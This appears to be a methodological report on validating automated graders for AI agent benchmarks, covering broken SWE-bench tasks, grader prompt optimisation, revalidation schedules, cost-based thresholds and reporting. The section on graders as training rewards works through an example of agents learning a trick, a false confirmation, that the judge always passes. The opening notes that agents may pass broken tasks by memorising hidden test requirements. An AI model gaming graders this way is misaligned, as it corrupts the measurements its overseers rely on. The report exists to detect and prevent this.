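Agents can pass some broken tasks. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an agent with the higher score passes 587 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the lower count of broken tasks, or 105 by the higher. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and agents may guess or remember what the other tests require.

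### Why grader errors matter more as scores rise

Broken tasks account for a growing share of failures as agents improve, and on SWE-bench Verified they probably accounted for most of them by early 2026. OpenAI's 59.4% corresponds to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The last column below assumes that an agent solves none of those 82:

| Score | Failed tasks | Share of failures on flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|
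| 33.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 334 | 25% |
| 74.9% (best score about six months before the audit) | 126 | 65% |
| 80.9% (best score at the time of the audit) | 96 | 85% |

In practice, agents solve some flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the top agent also solved 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, the other 51 would still account for more than half of its failures. Solving 31 tasks adds 6.2 percentage points to a score, slightly more than the top score rose in the six months before the audit. At this level, a small lead may show only that one model has memorized more of the hidden requirements.

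Evaluators can use this calculation to decide when to recheck a benchmark. If b of its n tasks may be broken, they could account for half of an agent's failures once the agent's score reaches 1 − 2b/n. For SWE-bench Verified, this is about 67%.

Wrong verdicts can distort other measures even more than they distort the success rate. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes Princeton University researchers' tests of how well agents predict their own success on tau-bench. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers excluded tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent's predictions looked better.

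### When developers optimise a grader

Developers often improve a grader by testing one version after another on the same labelled runs. Rosset and colleagues tested how well an AI agent could do this work. In one experiment, they deleted the Universal Verifier's prompts, about 2,000 lines written by a human expert, and had the agent write new ones. In another, the agent continued from the expert's best version. The experiments used this loop:

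1. The agent changes the verifier's prompts or code.
2. The new version grades the 140 in-house runs.
3. The system keeps changes that improve kappa, but reverses any that increase false reassurance.
4. In the experiment without the expert's prompts, a second agent checks that the new prompts do not contain memorised test cases.

Without the expert's prompts, the agent reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day. The expert had reached about 0.7 in three weeks. When the agent started from the expert's version, it exceeded the expert's best result.

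The limit on false reassurance is sensible, because a change can raise kappa while letting more failed runs pass. According to the log, the system reversed one change when false reassurance on process verdicts reached 8.82%, and two more at 5.88%. But these rates are consistent with three and two errors out of only 34 failed runs, so a single verdict could decide whether a change was kept.

The verifier's kappa also varied between repetitions with identical prompts. At one point, this variation led the system to reject a change because kappa had fallen. The system then remeasured the previous version, found that its high score was due to chance, and accepted the same change on the next attempt.

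Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes progress look larger than it is. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and repeated measurements of kappa have a standard deviation of 0.03, as for the Universal Verifier on these runs. If each version is measured once, the highest score will be about 0.05 too high on average. Searching the prompts for memorised cases cannot rule out this error, because a general rule may also happen to suit the 140 runs, so separate runs are needed to measure how much of the improvement is real.

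In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) also found problems with automatic optimisation. They compared five grading methods on essays, biology answers, replies to harmful requests and logs of agents ordering DNA. The simplest method, a single prompt with one rubric, gave the largest and most consistent improvement over the baseline graders. Prompt optimisation often added noise or overfitted the synthetic examples used for tuning. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1, and none of the tasks involved long series of screenshots, so more elaborate designs may still help with grading web agents.

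### Graders as training rewards

A grader's accuracy is harder to maintain when its verdicts are used to train an agent, because the agent can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Suppose a developer trains each new version of an agent to imitate the runs that a judge passed. At first, 20% of runs succeed and 78% fail in ordinary ways. The other 2% also fail, but the judge always passes them because they use a trick, such as displaying a false confirmation. The judge passes 70% of the successes and none of the ordinary failures.

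If each version reproduces the mix of runs it learned from, the results look like this:

| Version | Real successes | Tricks | Ordinary failures | Success rate the judge reports | False reassurance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 77% | 23% | 0% | 77% | 100% |

Training raises the true success rate a lot at first, but after version 2 that rate falls while the reported rate keeps rising. The judge's false reassurance rate goes from 2.5% to 100%, even though the judge has not changed, because the only failures left are those it cannot detect. False alarms make this worse. The judge passes only 70% of real successes but passes the trick every time, so the trick keeps spreading.

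Real training is less tidy, but the example shows why validating a grader only before training is not enough. People need to label new runs throughout training, especially runs that earned a high reward. A second grader that never supplies rewards can serve as a check. If the two graders report increasingly different success rates, the agent may be learning to pass the first grader instead of doing the task. The agent also must not be able to read or change anything that affects its score.

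Runs that fail because of the environment also need separate treatment. Developers can leave them out of training or reward the agent with a process score, which does not penalise it for obstacles outside its control.

### A routine for revalidation

Developers need two sets of labelled runs. The first is a fixed set of known cases on which they rerun the grader after every change to it. It can include reference solutions, no-ops, near-misses, runs with planted faults alongside the clean originals, and runs that an earlier version graded wrongly. Developers should examine every verdict that changes, because ten new errors and ten corrected ones leave accuracy the same. Repeating the test a few times shows which verdicts change at random.

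The second set stays out of development and is used to estimate accuracy. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes tuning a judge and measuring drift with labels that people give before seeing the machine's scores. These two uses need separate sets of runs.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests keeping 20% to 30% of test items for the final evaluation, but notes that the absolute number matters more. That advice is for testing models, and applying it to a grader could leave too few runs. Out of 140 labelled runs, at most 42 would be set aside, of which about 18 might be failures. Even if the grader made no mistakes on those 18, its false reassurance rate could still be 15%.

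The tests to repeat depend on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Judge model, prompt or settings | The fixed set, then the held-out set |
| Model provider or its software | The fixed set |
| Agent | Human labels on a sample of its passed and failed runs |
| Tasks or their environment | Reference solutions, no-ops and near-misses, then labels on new runs |
| Definition of success or safety policy | Labels on the existing reference set, then all tests of the grader |
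| Scores high enough for broken tasks to dominate the failures | An audit of the remaining failures and a sample of passes |
| No known change | The fixed set, at regular intervals |

The last row is necessary because providers can change how they run a model without changing its name. According to the network's guidance, such changes can affect results in ways that do not show up in averages.

The guidance also recommends version numbers that distinguish major changes from minor ones. For each run, evaluators should record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings, and keep the judge's logs as well as the agent's. Epoch AI provides a useful example of a public record on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it labels the benchmark as flawed, reports that it uses 484 of the 500 tasks, and notes a major upgrade to its agent software in February 2026.

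When a new version of a grader gives different verdicts, evaluators should use it to regrade the old trajectories. Otherwise, a change in the grader may look like a change in the agents.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

How accurate a grader has to be depends on what its mistakes cost. For a safety judge, with "unsafe" as the positive verdict,

expected cost per run = unsafe share × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + safe share × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

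Suppose 1% of runs are unsafe, a miss costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $20 of a reviewer's time. The company will accept an average cost of $5 per run. If the judge flags 5% of safe runs, false alarms cost about $1 per run. That leaves $4 for misses, so the judge may miss at most 8% of unsafe runs. If 5% of runs were unsafe, the judge could miss at most 1.6% of them.

The judge should meet this limit even at the worse end of its confidence interval. A tester needs 36 unsafe runs with no misses, or 58 with one, to show with 95% confidence that a judge misses at most 8% of unsafe runs.

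This calculation works when each verdict leads to a separate decision. For ranking agents, it matters more whether the errors favour one of them.

### What to report

Official guidance on automated grading is recent. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers benchmark tests of language models and agents. The Princeton researchers' comment describes the draft's main practices. The international network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in a document published in July. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls that document the network's first best-practice guidance. The network's guidance leaves tests of agents out of scope but says that many of its practices apply to them. Dev and colleagues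 wrote their report for RAND, a US research organisation.

| | NIST draft | International network | RAND report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the grader | Debug the evaluation and look for common faults | Compare the grader with human judgements on a representative sample, and check its bias and calibration | Compare the grader with experts in the field before using it |
| Using the grader | Design the evaluation so that models can be compared fairly | Use the same criteria, rubrics and grader for every model, and consider using several judges | Use one rubric in one prompt by default, and avoid complex optimisation unless evidence from the field supports it |
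| Reporting | Report uncertainty, consider giving results for individual tasks, share transcripts and qualify claims | Report uncertainty, label versions and keep full logs | No specific advice on reporting |

Some of this advice needs care when applied to agents, because a representative sample may contain hardly any unsafe runs and the same grader can have different error rates for different agents. The network's guidance sets no minimum number of labels or maximum error rate.

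RAND also recommends using automated graders to replace or assist non-expert human graders. It compared automated graders with such people in a small pilot, with three people on each of two datasets, neither of which involved agents.

A useful report on a completion judge would contain information like this (the numbers are invented):

- **Grader:** version 2.1, with its model, provider, settings and prompt. It receives the request, all actions and screenshots, and the final reply.
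- **Definition:** the written rules for success, including how they treat side effects and blocked websites.
- **Reference set:** 200 held-out runs from two agents, 120 successful and 80 failed. Two people labelled each run without seeing the judge's verdict, with a kappa of 0.72.
- **False alarms:** 18 of 120 successful runs, or 15% (95% interval 9% to 23%).
- **False reassurance:** 4 of 80 failed runs, or 5% (1% to 12%).
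- **Exclusions:** 12 runs with a confirmed environment failure and 3 on which the judge abstained.
- **Agent's success rate:** 60% of 500 runs as graded, or 69% after correction (61% to 77%).
- **Changes since validation:** none to the grader, tasks or agents.

The raw counts are particularly useful because readers can use them to calculate precision, kappa or any other measure for the base rate they expect. The report should also give the counts separately for each agent.
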